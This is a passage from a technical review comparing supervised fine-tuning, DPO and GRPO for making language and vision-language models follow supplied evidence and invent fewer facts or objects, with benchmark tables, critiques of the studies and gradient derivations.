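where $n_{\text{text}}$ and $n_{\text{memory}}$ are the numbers of answers that match each source. The starting model scored 55.8%. The table gives gains over that in percentage points. Gupta and Gupta repeated some of the recipes with four random seeds.

| Recipe | Gain, one run | Mean gain, four seeds |
|---|---|---|
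| GRPO, reward for the right answer | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| The same, with a prompt that stresses the evidence | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| GRPO, added reward for citing the right passages | 0.4 | |
| GRPO, added reward for answers the text makes more likely | 1.8 | |
| GRPO on conflicting texts, reward for the text's answer | 0.8 | |
| SFT without conflicting texts | 2.5 | |
| SFT on conflicting, ordinary and irrelevant texts | 4.4 | 4.7 |
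| SFT on 78% conflicting and 22% ordinary texts | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| DPO on ConFiQA pairs | 8.7 | 9.2 |

DPO gained only about 3 points more than the best SFT recipe. SFT on mostly conflicting texts beat SFT without any by 4.4 points, so most of its gain came from the choice of examples. For both GRPO recipes with four seeds, the 95% interval includes zero.

DPO's lead is far larger on ConFiQA, the source of its training pairs. There it raised the 1.5B model's update rate from 58.6% to 96.4%, and it reached at least 94% on four other models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On FaithEval, a multiple-choice test with altered passages, the 1.5B model went from 68.4% to 71.6% with DPO and 70.5% with conflict SFT. On Llama 3.2 3B, SFT scored slightly higher, at 78.4% to DPO's 77.9%. Gupta and Gupta don't rank the two methods on FaithEval because the order changes with how they read the answers. DPO's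 gain on the 1.5B model shrinks from 38 points to 9 and then to 3 as the test becomes less like its training pairs.

SFT may also do better on ConFiQA than the main comparison suggests. The mixture with irrelevant texts reached 90.4%, but this is based on only the 52 answers that clearly matched either the text or memory, so the true figure could be quite a bit lower or higher.

### Unequal recipes

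Gupta and Gupta compare complete training recipes, not just the DPO and SFT losses. They trained with DPO on 4,500 pairs for three epochs and with SFT on 1,500 examples for two, for totals of 13,500 pairs and 3,000 examples, counting repeats. The DPO pairs also came from a different dataset.

The extra training probably doesn't explain DPO's result on ConFiQA. In a run that Gupta and Gupta tracked, the update rate reached 93.2% after a fifth of the steps, or roughly 2,700 pairs, and 96.1% by the end. But the 3-point lead on CounterFact is small enough that more or better-matched data could explain it. An SFT run on ConFiQA's chosen answers with the same budget would have been a more useful comparison.

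GRPO was at a different disadvantage. Four of its five training recipes used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from two passages. Those passages are true, so a correct answer from memory earns the same reward as one taken from the text. Training raised the model's HotpotQA score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, from 44.2 to 56.3 out of 100, but didn't make the model much more likely to rely on a text over its memory.

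The wrong reward can't be the only cause, though, because the fifth recipe rewarded the text's answer on conflicting passages and gained only 0.8 points in its single run. For 61.3% of the training questions, all eight of the model's answers earned the same reward, which left GRPO nothing to learn from. Gupta and Gupta tried to fix this with a short round of SFT on 200 examples. The text's answer then appeared in at least one of the eight attempts on 45.3% of questions, up from 38.0%, and the update rate rose by 2.3 points. But the rewards were still identical in about 62% of the groups, and running the same GRPO recipe after the SFT added only 0.1 points. The experiment doesn't show what GRPO would do with training questions where the rewards differed more often.

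### Following a false text and being right

All these tests reward a model for repeating false statements from the supplied text. This is appropriate when the user wants to know what a contract or a fictional story contains, or when the text is newer than the model's training data, but not when the text has an error and the user wants the truth.

On ConFiQA, Bi and colleagues count an answer as faithful only if it gives the altered passage's answer without disputing it or mentioning the correct one. An answer fails if it reports the passage's claim and then warns that the claim is false. GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, followed the passage on just 12.1% of the single-fact questions, compared with 61.5% for the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Some of GPT-4o's failures may be answers that a careful reader would prefer.

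HotpotQA roughly shows how DPO affects answers when the text is true. The score hardly changed on the 1.5B model (44.2 to 44.4), but it fell from 56.6 to 53.6 on the 3B version and by 9.5 points on Llama 3.2 3B. Training a model to favor the text in a conflict did not make it better at finding answers in ordinary passages, and sometimes made it worse. Part of the drop may be due to format, since ConFiQA's answers spell out their reasoning and extra words lower an overlap score.

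Bi and colleagues' DPO models still seem to recall facts when there is no text to follow. On TruthfulQA without passages, the share of questions on which a model ranked the true answer first changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 points. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method much on ordinary retrieval, where most documents are correct and the harder problem is often to use the relevant one.

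The exact size of the gains is uncertain too. Gupta and Gupta scored answers with a program that searches for the expected words, and its verdicts agreed only moderately with those of a language model used as a judge. One of the two researchers labelled 100 answers without seeing either verdict, and these labels matched the judge's verdicts more often than the program's. In the sample the judge scored, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the text from 46% to 70% on ConFiQA and from 45% to 61% on CounterFact. These are shares of all answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the update rates, but they suggest that DPO's gain depends less on the test data resembling the training data than the gains of 37.8 and 9.2 points imply. Gupta and Gupta did not check the SFT and GRPO results this way.

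### A mechanism already in the model

SFT and DPO could each teach a new skill, or they could strengthen a tendency that the model already has. Gupta and Gupta looked for that tendency before any training. They averaged the starting model's internal activations at one layer over the items where it followed the text, did the same for the items where it followed memory, and took the difference:

$$d=\bar h_{\text{text}}-\bar h_{\text{memory}}$$

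Adding a multiple of $d$ to the activations pushes the model towards the text, and subtracting it pushes the model back towards memory. On 137 ConFiQA questions, the untrained model followed the text 46.7% of the time, the same model with $d$ added 56.9%, and the DPO model 75.9%. The addition therefore recovered

$$\frac{56.9-46.7}{75.9-46.7}\approx 35\%$$

of DPO's gain with no training. A larger dose recovered 40%, but it altered the model's other predictions more than the researchers' limit allowed. Random directions of the same size did nothing useful.

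Subtracting $d$ had the opposite effect, making the trained models follow the text less often. The DPO model followed it 42.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when the researchers subtracted a random direction of equal size. For the conflict SFT model, the figures were 26.7% and 67.2%. Some of the drop came from general damage to the model, because the DPO model also failed more often to give a clear answer either way.

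Evidence from the attention heads supports the same conclusion. Gupta and Gupta switched off the starting model's 336 heads one at a time and listed the eight that mattered most to following the text. They did the same for six of the trained versions, and each new list shared seven or eight heads with the first. A similar list of heads for recalling facts shared none with the first.

SFT and DPO seem to strengthen the same existing tendency, DPO more than SFT. This would help explain why DPO got most of its gain so early. It would also explain why the reworded prompt, which changes nothing inside the model, reached 55.5% on the same questions, almost as much as adding $d$. A developer who can control the prompt may want to try rewording it before training. The experiments don't rule out that training also builds something new that these measurements miss. The tendency may itself come from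 Qwen's earlier instruction tuning.

### Rewards aimed at the evidence

Gupta and Gupta leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning can improve grounding. They cite two 2026 papers that directly reward the use of evidence. *LongRLVR* adds a checkable reward for context to the usual reward for a right answer, and *EvidenceRL* uses GRPO with an explicit reward for agreement with the evidence. They also mention a 2025 experiment in which GRPO beat DPO at making a 14-billion-parameter model's written reasoning faithful, a related but different goal.

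A right-or-wrong reward gives the same score to a correct answer drawn from the passage and a correct answer from memory. If the reward instead scores the first higher, GRPO can train the model to favor answers drawn from the passage. The three-valued reward in TruthRL also gives different scores to answers that a right-or-wrong reward scores equally.

The difficulty is to detect which answer really used the evidence. Two of Gupta and Gupta's recipes tried partial signals, at lower weight than the answer itself. One rewarded citations of the right passages. The other rewarded answers that were more probable with the text $c$ than without it, by the amount

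$$\log \pi(a\mid q,c)-\log \pi(a\mid q)$$

for an answer $a$ to a question $q$. They gained 0.4 and 1.8 points. A model can learn to cite the right passage, or to give answers that happen to agree with it, and still go with its memory when the two conflict.

### When the hallucination score is already zero

In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, Pandya (2026) found no benefit from GRPO for dialogue in English and Hindi, even though the reward included grounding. The study trained six models to answer from numbered passages and cite them. Training began with translation, followed by SFT on English dialogues with citations, SFT on both languages, and finally GRPO. The GRPO reward combined consistency with the passages, correct citations and several smaller terms.

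The table combines both languages. The fact score is an automatic estimate, from 0 to 1, of how consistent the answer is with the facts. Pandya calls it FactScore, but it differs from the claim-by-claim measure of the same name.

| Model | Hallucination rate: untrained | After SFT | After GRPO | Fact score: after SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 250M | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.096 | 0.098 |
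| Flan-T5 780M | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Flan-T5 3B | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.401 | 0.393 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.226 | 0.229 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.151 | 0.155 |

SFT had already brought the hallucination rate to zero for four of the six models, so GRPO could not lower it further. Pandya defines this rate as the share of answers with unsupported claims. Rates of zero are hard to reconcile with fact scores near 0.1, so they don't seem to show that the answers were sound. The smallest model had a rate of only 0.5% before any of this training, so it had little room to improve even then.

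In one of Pandya's examples, Llama 3.2 1B was asked to confirm a restaurant booking and gave the reference number 1ZQDOZ1A, where the expected answer has ENOALFAV. Yet that model's hallucination rate in English at this stage was 0.0%. The made-up number is a specific claim, so it does not fit Pandya's suggestion that the model avoids errors by avoiding specific claims.

The fact score did leave room for a gain, but GRPO changed it by no more than 0.008. The fact score is also a doubtful measure, because Gemma's fell from 0.517 to 0.101 in the stage that taught it to cite, even as its answers became much more similar to the reference answers. The GRPO stage was also short, with 500 steps and four answers per prompt, and for five of the six models the reward ended below its earlier peak. In Gupta and Gupta's GRPO runs, the models learned to get higher rewards without much improvement in grounding,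 whereas in most of Pandya's runs they hardly learned to get higher rewards at all. Pandya therefore limits the finding to this configuration, and it is weak evidence on whether a well-run GRPO stage would add to SFT.

SFT's effect on grounding is uncertain for a similar reason. Pandya removed the cited passage from the prompt and checked whether the citation disappeared, as it should if the model relies on the passage. In the smallest Flan-T5 model, 65% of citations disappeared before SFT and 89% after. In Mistral 7B, the share fell from 77% to zero, although the model still scored 0.77 out of 1 for citing the right passages. Mistral had learned where a citation belongs in a sentence and kept citing passages after they were removed.

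## Does the answer change for models that see and hear?

An early experiment on image models varied both the supervised data and the preference training, and better supervised data reduced confabulation more than ordinary preference training did. Later preference methods have cut invented objects much further, but their main comparisons leave out supervised fine-tuning on the same answers. Images also add a difficulty for both kinds of training, because a model can lower its loss without making much use of the picture. Almost all of this evidence concerns images rather than sound.

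### Why models describe things that are not there

When a model mentions an object that isn't in the image, researchers call it object hallucination. One cause is that the model relies on associations between words in text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an empty road. Because cars and roads often occur together in text, the model answers that a car is driving on it.

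Training examples are another cause. The developers of LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, had a text-only version of GPT-4 write roughly 150,000 training examples from captions and object positions, without seeing the images. Sun, Shen and colleagues point out in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) that some of these examples don't match their pictures. Accurate examples can also teach a model to guess if they mention details the model can't make out, just as unfamiliar facts do in text training.

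Some errors occur even when the model attends to the right place. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) show a model misreading bus number 727 as 720 while attending to the number. When they enlarged the regions that LLaVA-1.5 attended to, its accuracy at reading text in images rose from 49.3% to 58.1%, and its score on questions about whether objects were present rose from 85.3 to 87.5. They conclude that models often fail to rely on evidence they have already located. But enlarging small text also makes it easier to see, so better perception may explain part of the gain in reading accuracy.

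### What the tests count

| Test | Task | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | Say whether a named object is in the image | Accuracy, precision and F1 |
| AMBER | Describe 1,004 images (a second part has yes/no questions) | Hallucination rate: share of descriptions with at least one invented object. Coverage: share of the objects present that the model mentions |
| Object HalBench | Describe photographs with labelled objects | The two CHAIR rates, by answer and by mention |
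| MMHal-Bench | Answer 96 open questions about objects, counts, positions and so on | A quality score and a hallucination rate, both from GPT-4 |

Yes/no questions and descriptions can give different results, since a model may correctly answer "no" when asked whether an image contains a dog and still mention one when describing the image. Precision on POPE is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and F1 combines it with the share of objects present in the images for which the model answers "yes".

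Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench to cover errors other than invented objects. Its judge had no access to the images, so it compared each answer with a human-written one and a list of the image's contents. The researchers chose questions that a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA got wrong, which puts that model, and probably closely related ones, at a disadvantage.

### Richer data or human preferences

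Sun and colleagues improved LLaVA in two steps. They first took 98,000 LLaVA conversations and added 83,000 yes/no questions, 16,000 multiple-choice questions and 23,000 captions from human-annotated datasets. SFT on this mixture produced LLaVA-SFT+. They then collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000, telling raters to choose the answer with less hallucination and to consider helpfulness only when neither answer contained any. RLHF on these preferences produced LLaVA-RLHF.

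The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. LLaVA-Bench rates general helpfulness.

| Training | POPE (F1) | MMHal-Bench score | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on LLaVA conversations | 76.0 | 1.3 | 81.0 |
| The same, with yes/no questions added | 82.0 | 2.0 | 30.4 |
| The same, with all three sets added (LLaVA-SFT+) | 82.7 | 1.8 | 86.3 |
| RLHF without the added SFT data | 78.2 | 1.4 | 85.4 |
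| RLHF after LLaVA-SFT+ | 82.7 | 1.8 | 87.8 |
| RLHF after LLaVA-SFT+, larger reward model | 82.7 | 1.8 | 93.4 |
| The same, with facts given to the reward model | 81.5 | 2.1 | 94.1 |

The richer supervised data raised POPE scores by 6.7 points and MMHal-Bench scores by 0.5. Ordinary RLHF raised POPE by 2.2 and MMHal-Bench by 0.1 after training on the original data, but raised neither after training on the richer data. The final version of RLHF raised MMHal-Bench by 0.3 but lowered POPE by 1.2. In Sun and colleagues' table, the richer data accounts for most of the total MMHal-Bench gain, from 1.3 to 2.1, although they conclude that supervised data does little for that benchmark.

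The second row shows why one test isn't enough. Adding only yes/no questions gave the best MMHal-Bench score of any SFT model, but the LLaVA-Bench score fell from 81.0 to 30.4. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, and training on so many one-word answers probably made the model terse.

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model started as a copy of the SFT model, so it missed many of the same errors, and the model being trained learned to earn reward with longer answers. Sun and colleagues showed the reward model five human captions of the image, or written explanations of the correct answer, so that it could spot claims that contradicted them. They also penalised long answers, and wrong answers to questions with a known answer. The gain in the last row therefore comes from the extra human-written facts as well as from preferences.

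Longer, more detailed answers could still mislead. One photograph shows a sign welcoming people to Houston. LLaVA-SFT+ said the place was the Houston airport, while LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental and said the scene was in baggage claim. Sun and colleagues present the second answer as more helpful, but their reference answer supports only that it is an airport in Houston.

They also used the reward model to filter out 30% to 70% of LLaVA's training data before SFT. Scores on POPE and MMHal-Bench hardly changed. This is a weak test of supervised data, because the reward model could only filter answers that GPT-4 had written without seeing the images. SFT on the best of the model's own answers might have done better.

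### Supervised data that require looking

One supervised remedy is to train the model on questions about things the picture doesn't show, so that it can't learn to agree with every question. Liu, Lin and colleagues included such negative questions in their dataset LRV-Instruction (2023). The yes/no questions in LLaVA-SFT+ probably helped in a similar way, although they also gave the model practice with POPE's format.

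Bai, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination at a Glance*, went further and changed the pictures. A vision-language model proposed a small edit to a photograph, such as removing an object, changing a count or moving something, and an image generator made it. Other models then captioned both versions and described the difference. After filtering, the dataset had more than 50,000 examples covering 11 kinds of change. Habits of language give a model little help in telling the two pictures apart, since both would normally get almost the same description.

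SFT on these examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at spotting small differences from 39.7% to 51.6%, close to GPT-4o's 51.3% but far below people's 95.2%. Most of that test came from the same editing process as the training data. On 35 pairs of real photographs, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 74.2%, a gain of only two pairs.

The training also helped on some unrelated tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's counting accuracy rose from 50.0% to 59.2%, and its score on MME, a broad test of perception, rose from 1,685 to 1,702. Its precision on POPE rose from 96.3% to 97.5%, and the older Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 92.5% to 96.3%. But Bai and colleagues report only precision for POPE, which can rise because a model answers "yes" less often. LLaVA-1.6 7B also became more precise on POPE, but its MME score fell from 1,442 to 1,421.

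Their main experiments compare the trained models with untrained ones, not with preference-trained ones. They also don't test training on the same number of ordinary captions, so it is uncertain how much the edits themselves help.

### What plain DPO does to descriptions

In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 180,000 preference pairs. The dataset's creators had made the rejected answers by weakening the image or having a language model insert errors. SEED, in the last column, is a general multiple-choice test about images.

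| Model and training | AMBER hallucination rate | Invented share of mentioned objects | Coverage | SEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, untrained | 36.4% | 7.8% | 51.0% | 66.1% |
| DPO | 35.7% | 5.5% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| DA-DPO | 28.0% | 4.3% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, untrained | 33.9% | 7.1% | 52.4% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 45.7% | 6.6% | 61.9% | 53.5% |
| DA-DPO | 32.2% | 5.1% | 59.0% | 61.4% |
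| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, untrained | 70.4% | 8.4% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| DPO | 59.0% | 7.7% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| DA-DPO | 51.8% | 7.0% | 64.1% | 75.6% |

On the 13B model, DPO made descriptions more likely to contain an invented object, although each object mentioned was slightly less likely to be invented. The descriptions covered more of the scene, so there were more chances for an error. The same conflict occurs in text when precision and the number of false claims both rise.

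Qiu and colleagues blame DPO's side effects on easy pairs, in which the rejected answer is obviously wrong. The model keeps widening the gap on these and learns less from subtle errors. DA-DPO changes the loss to

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\hat\beta\,m)\right],\qquad \hat\beta=1+w\,\hat c+(1-w)\,\hat g$$

where $m$ is the usual DPO gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The scores $\hat c$ and $\hat g$ lie between 0 and 1 and rank how clearly two existing models separate the answers. One is CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image, and the other is LLaVA. The weight $w$ depends on how often each model prefers the right answer.

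An easy pair has $\hat\beta$ near 2 and a hard one near 1. The easy pair pushes the model harder at first, but its loss flattens sooner, so by the time $m$ reaches 3 it pushes only about a tenth as hard as the hard pair. Dropping the easiest pairs altogether worked less well, leaving SEED accuracy for the 7B model at 50% to 52%.

DA-DPO reduced the damage to general abilities but didn't remove it. On GQA, a test of visual reasoning, the 7B model scored 62.0% before training, 45.3% after DPO and 59.8% after DA-DPO. Its MME perception score fell by about 100 points with either method.

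The plain DPO result for the 7B model comes from another team's released weights, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. But Qiu and colleagues also used both methods to train models on the human comparisons that Sun and colleagues collected. The hallucination rate was 33.7% with DPO and 27.6% with DA-DPO, and coverage was almost identical.

### Making preferences depend on the picture

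Both answers in an ordinary preference pair come with the same image, so a model can lower the DPO loss by learning which wording raters tend to prefer, without checking either answer against the image.

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, tested a related weakness, which is whether the model uses a helpful caption supplied with the image. They measured

$$\text{CPG}=m(v,q,c)-m(v,q)$$

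where $m$ is again the DPO gap, $v$ is the image, $q$ the question and $c$ the caption. A positive value means that the caption strengthens the model's preference for the accurate answer. After DPO, most values were close to zero. Their method, C²-DPO, adds a loss that falls as CPG rises, and another that keeps the accurate answer ahead when the caption is missing.

The table gives the share of answers with invented objects for Qwen2-VL-2B.

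| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 35.5% |
| DPO, no captions in the data | 6.0% | 39.9% |
| DPO, captions in the data | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| C²-DPO, contrast with a missing caption | 1.6% | 16.1% |
| C²-DPO, contrast with a missing image | 1.6% | 18.2% |

Most of the improvement came from adding captions to the training data, and the new loss contributed much less. Without captions, DPO raised the score on one test and lowered it on the other. The version that contrasts an image with no image did slightly worse on AMBER than DPO with captions. Ko and colleagues therefore have good evidence that DPO underuses a caption, but little evidence that their loss corrects a tendency to ignore the image.

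Wu and colleagues used an image generator to delete or replace objects in pictures, then trained LLaVA-1.5 7B to give the same answer a higher probability with the original image than with the edited one. Their second loss contrasts the original instruction with an altered one, and their third is ordinary DPO on two responses. All three losses give extra weight to the words that name key objects. The video loss in *OmniDPO* works in the same way as the image loss.

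| Training | Object HalBench, answers with invented objects | MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 19.1% | 36.6% |
| All three preferences | 7.2% | 25.6% |
| Without image preferences | 10.8% | 34.4% |
| Without instruction preferences | 8.5% | 30.9% |
| Without response preferences | 11.2% | 32.1% |

Image preferences mattered most on MMHal-Bench. The version in the last row was trained without comparing good responses with bad ones, yet it beat ordinary DPO on both tests. The paper's headline reduction of 85.9% on Object HalBench is relative to the untrained model, and the reduction relative to DPO is about 63%.

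The choice of pairs had a larger effect than the choice of loss. With the POVID pairs, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 48.9% with DPO and 38.1% with the full method. With the RLAIF-V pairs, the rates were 19.1% and 7.2%. Changing the pairs lowered the rate by about 30 points with either method, while changing the loss lowered it by 11 or 12. RLAIF-V is nearly five times as large as POVID, and LLaVA-1.5 wrote its responses, so it's unclear which difference between the sets mattered.

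None of these three papers includes SFT on the chosen answers in its main comparisons. They are good evidence that some preference methods beat plain DPO, but they don't show that preference training beats SFT. In text-only models, SFT on selected answers came close to one round of preference training in precision, so the missing baseline may not be weak.

### Do the gains come from saying less?

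In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) used an object detector to rank pairs of LLaVA-1.5's own answers, preferring the one with the lower share of invented objects. This reward ignores what an answer leaves out, so it doesn't penalize a model that invents fewer objects by mentioning fewer overall.

They ran DPO with several values of $\beta$, the constant that holds the model near its starting point. With $\beta=0.5$, the AMBER hallucination rate fell from 35.0% to 18.4% and coverage fell from 51.7% to 48.7%. With $\beta=0.2$, the two figures fell to 14.7% and 46.6%. Mentioning fewer objects explains only part of the drop in hallucination, because the share of mentioned objects that were invented also fell, from 7.6% to 3.0%. A rival method, REVERSE, reached a hallucination rate of 10.2%, but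 its coverage was only 26.9%. A developer who compared only hallucination rates would choose REVERSE, which leaves out nearly three-quarters of the objects.

The answer also varies between models. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, DA-DPO made the two LLaVA-1.5 models mention more of the scene and invent less. With LLaVA-OneVision, coverage of the scene fell by more than 10 points, while the share of mentions that were invented fell only from 8.4% to 7.0%. Much of the drop in its hallucination rate therefore probably came from less complete descriptions.

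### Newer models have less to gain

Much of the evidence for large gains comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that often invents objects. Zou and colleagues applied the same preference methods to LLaVA-1.5 and to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model. Their own method, OPPO, uses three versions of each picture: one with the relevant region enlarged, one unchanged and one with the whole image degraded. OPPO trains the model to favour an accurate answer more strongly when the evidence for it is clearer.

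| Training | LLaVA-1.5, AMBER hallucination rate | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 21.1% |
| DPO | 34.5% | 20.5% |
| OPPO | 14.9% | 19.2% |

Coverage rose with OPPO on both models, so shorter descriptions don't explain the gains. But the reduction was 25.5 points on the older model and only 1.9 on the newer one. Qwen's developers may already have removed the errors that this training corrects most easily. The training set was also small, at 8,000 examples, and harder or better-matched pairs might help more.

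Preference training also made the models less accurate on KIE-HVQA, a test of extracting information from documents. Accuracy fell from 43.5% to 29.0% after DPO and to 31.6% after OPPO. Zou and colleagues suggest that the models became worse at following the test's long instructions. Both methods slightly raised accuracy on another test of reading text in images.

Reasoning before answering can make confabulation worse. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two reasoning models scored worse on the AMBER benchmark than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they came from, and gave less attention to the image. The answer usually contained an invented object if the reasoning did, and almost never otherwise.

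Their remedy uses both kinds of training. They first ran SFT on the model's own answers, after removing the least informative 10% of the words in its reasoning. They then ran preference training. The rejected examples included reasoning that the model produced when part of the image was hidden, and the chosen examples contained reasoning that a stronger model had corrected.

Among descriptions of 300 images, the number with invented objects fell from 122 to 106 for the model Orsta-R1, but only from 110 to 105 for R1-Onevision. An earlier DPO method raised R1-Onevision's count to 117. The on-policy method of Yang and colleagues left R1-Onevision's count at 110 and raised Orsta-R1's to 125.

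The combined method made descriptions longer and more detailed, so these gains don't come from saying less. Fang and colleagues report that the SFT stage alone noticeably reduced hallucination without adding outside information. The preference stage used a stronger model and reference answers, so its contribution came from better information as well as a different loss.

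## If the training examples are the same, does the objective matter?

Two 2026 studies compared SFT and preference training on the same examples and got opposite results. SFT did better when the test scored what the model wrote, while DPO did better when the test compared the probabilities the model assigned to two ready-made answers.

### Completing code

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* trained small models to fill a gap in a file of code, as an editor's autocomplete does. A typical confabulation in this task is a call to a function that doesn't exist. Each training pair has a chosen answer, which is the code the developer wrote, and a rejected one, which is a plausible error that a stronger model made up, such as an invented method name. DPO and ORPO used both answers from 100,000 pairs, while SFT used only the chosen ones.

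The table shows how often each model reproduced the developer's code exactly on Delulu, a test of 1,950 gaps. In the "trimmed" columns, the researchers cut each output to the correct number of lines before scoring it.

| Training | 3B model | 3B, trimmed | 7B model | 7B, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 52.0% | 42.9% | 48.8% |
| SFT | 58.7% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| ORPO | 59.7% | 59.9% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
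| DPO | 13.3% | 16.9% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

ORPO's loss is the SFT loss plus a preference term, so the rejected answers seem to have added at most a point. DPO, which has no SFT term, left both models far worse than they were with no training.

Part of the task is to stop at the end of the gap. Trimming the output raises the untrained 7B model's score by 6 points, because some of its outputs are correct code followed by unneeded code. Every SFT example ends exactly where the gap does, and trimming makes almost no difference after SFT. Learning to stop therefore accounts for about a third of SFT's 18.8-point gain. On a set of longer Python gaps, the 3B model's score fell from 27.1% to 11.0% after SFT and 9.3% after ORPO, probably because the short training answers taught it to stop too early.

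The paper attributes DPO's collapse to outputs that continued past the end of the gap. Trimming the excess did raise the outputs' average similarity to the correct code from 0.36 to 0.62 on the 7B model. But exact matches rose by less than 2 points, so most outputs were already wrong before they reached the end of the gap. The paper does not report DPO's settings, and poor tuning could explain the collapse.

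It also argues that SFT does not need the rejected answers if the examples are hard enough. Three judge models marked each made-up error as correct or incorrect, without a warning that it might be an error. The researchers then ran SFT on three sets of 5,000 examples, sorted by how many judges had marked the error as correct. Scores were 32.7% for the easy set, 37.4% for the medium one and 37.7% for the hard one. The errors are not in the SFT data, so their difficulty can only help select which gaps to train on. All three scores are also below the untrained model's 42.9%, and the sets differed by less than a point in earlier runs with about 16,600 examples each. The main run did not select for difficulty, though all three judges marked 57% of its errors as correct. These results are weak evidence that hard examples help SFT.

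### Ranking legal answers

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained Ministral 8B to favour answers that the supplied passages support, and to favour declining when the passages don't contain the answer. They used the same 2,540 prompts, chosen answers, number of epochs and learning rate for SFT and DPO. On a general test, the model picked the better answer of a pair 56.8% of the time before training, 60.3% after SFT and 72.7% after DPO. On a legal test, the figures were 56.4%, 58.3% and 91.7%.

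The model "picks" an answer by giving it the higher probability:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)>\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

DPO trains almost exactly this gap between the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers, measured relative to the starting model, while SFT trains only the likelihood of the preferred answer. A model can pass the test even if both answers become less likely and a third, unsupported one becomes its usual reply. Franzone and colleagues wanted a model to judge other models' answers, and the score is reasonable for that purpose. They did not test what the trained models write, so the result is only weak evidence about confabulation in use.

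Their SFT run was also weak. Its loss covered the prompt as well as the answer, so with around ten passages in a legal prompt, most of the training signal came from reproducing the passages. Training also had a default limit of 1,024 tokens per example, so a long prompt could have left no room for the answer. The legal score may also overstate DPO's benefit. The researchers had rewritten refusals and rejected answers in both the training and test data to balance answer lengths, and the DPO model could have learned to recognize the rewriting. Some of the benefit does carry over to other material. On yes/no questions about US housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4% with DPO, though there is no SFT result for comparison.

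### The two gradients

A gradient gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and training takes small steps the other way. For one example, an SFT step follows

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

For DPO, the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is again the gap $\beta\log(\rho(y_w)/\rho(y_l))$, and its slope is $-\sigma(-m)$. Only $\pi_\theta$ changes during training, so by the chain rule,

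$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr]$$

The bracket contains the SFT step and a term that lowers the probability of the rejected answer. The weight in front of the bracket starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the gap grows, so a pair the model already separates well has little further effect.

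What the push does depends on where the lost probability goes. Suppose the model is choosing a single token, with a score $z_v$ for each token $v$ that the softmax function turns into a probability $\pi_v$. Pushing down the rejected token $l$ with step size $\eta$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_l=-\eta(1-\pi_l),\qquad \Delta z_v=+\eta\,\pi_v\quad\text{for every other token } v$$

Tokens that were already likely gain the most. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect and proves it for a simple classifier. The table applies the formula to invented numbers for the year a bridge opened, with $\eta=1$ and each year treated as one token.

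| Answer | Before | After pushing down 1850 | After pushing down 1923 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 (wrong, the model's favourite) | 70.0% | 80.6% | 59.6% |
| 1932 (correct) | 20.0% | 14.0% | 28.1% |
| 1937 (wrong) | 8.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 1850 (wrong, implausible) | 2.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

Rejecting 1923, the error the model is likely to make, moves probability to the other answers, mostly to the correct one. Rejecting 1850, which the model hardly ever gave, makes the confabulation worse because it moves probability from the correct year to 1923, the model's most likely answer.

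DPO pushes the chosen answer up while pushing the rejected one down. In this toy case, that would protect the chosen answer, because the $\pi_v$ terms from the two pushes cancel and only the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens change. Real answers are longer, so once the chosen and rejected answers diverge, much of the downward push falls on contexts that the chosen answer never reaches. A real model also can't adjust each score separately, so pushing down one answer also lowers similar ones.

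### Where the probability goes

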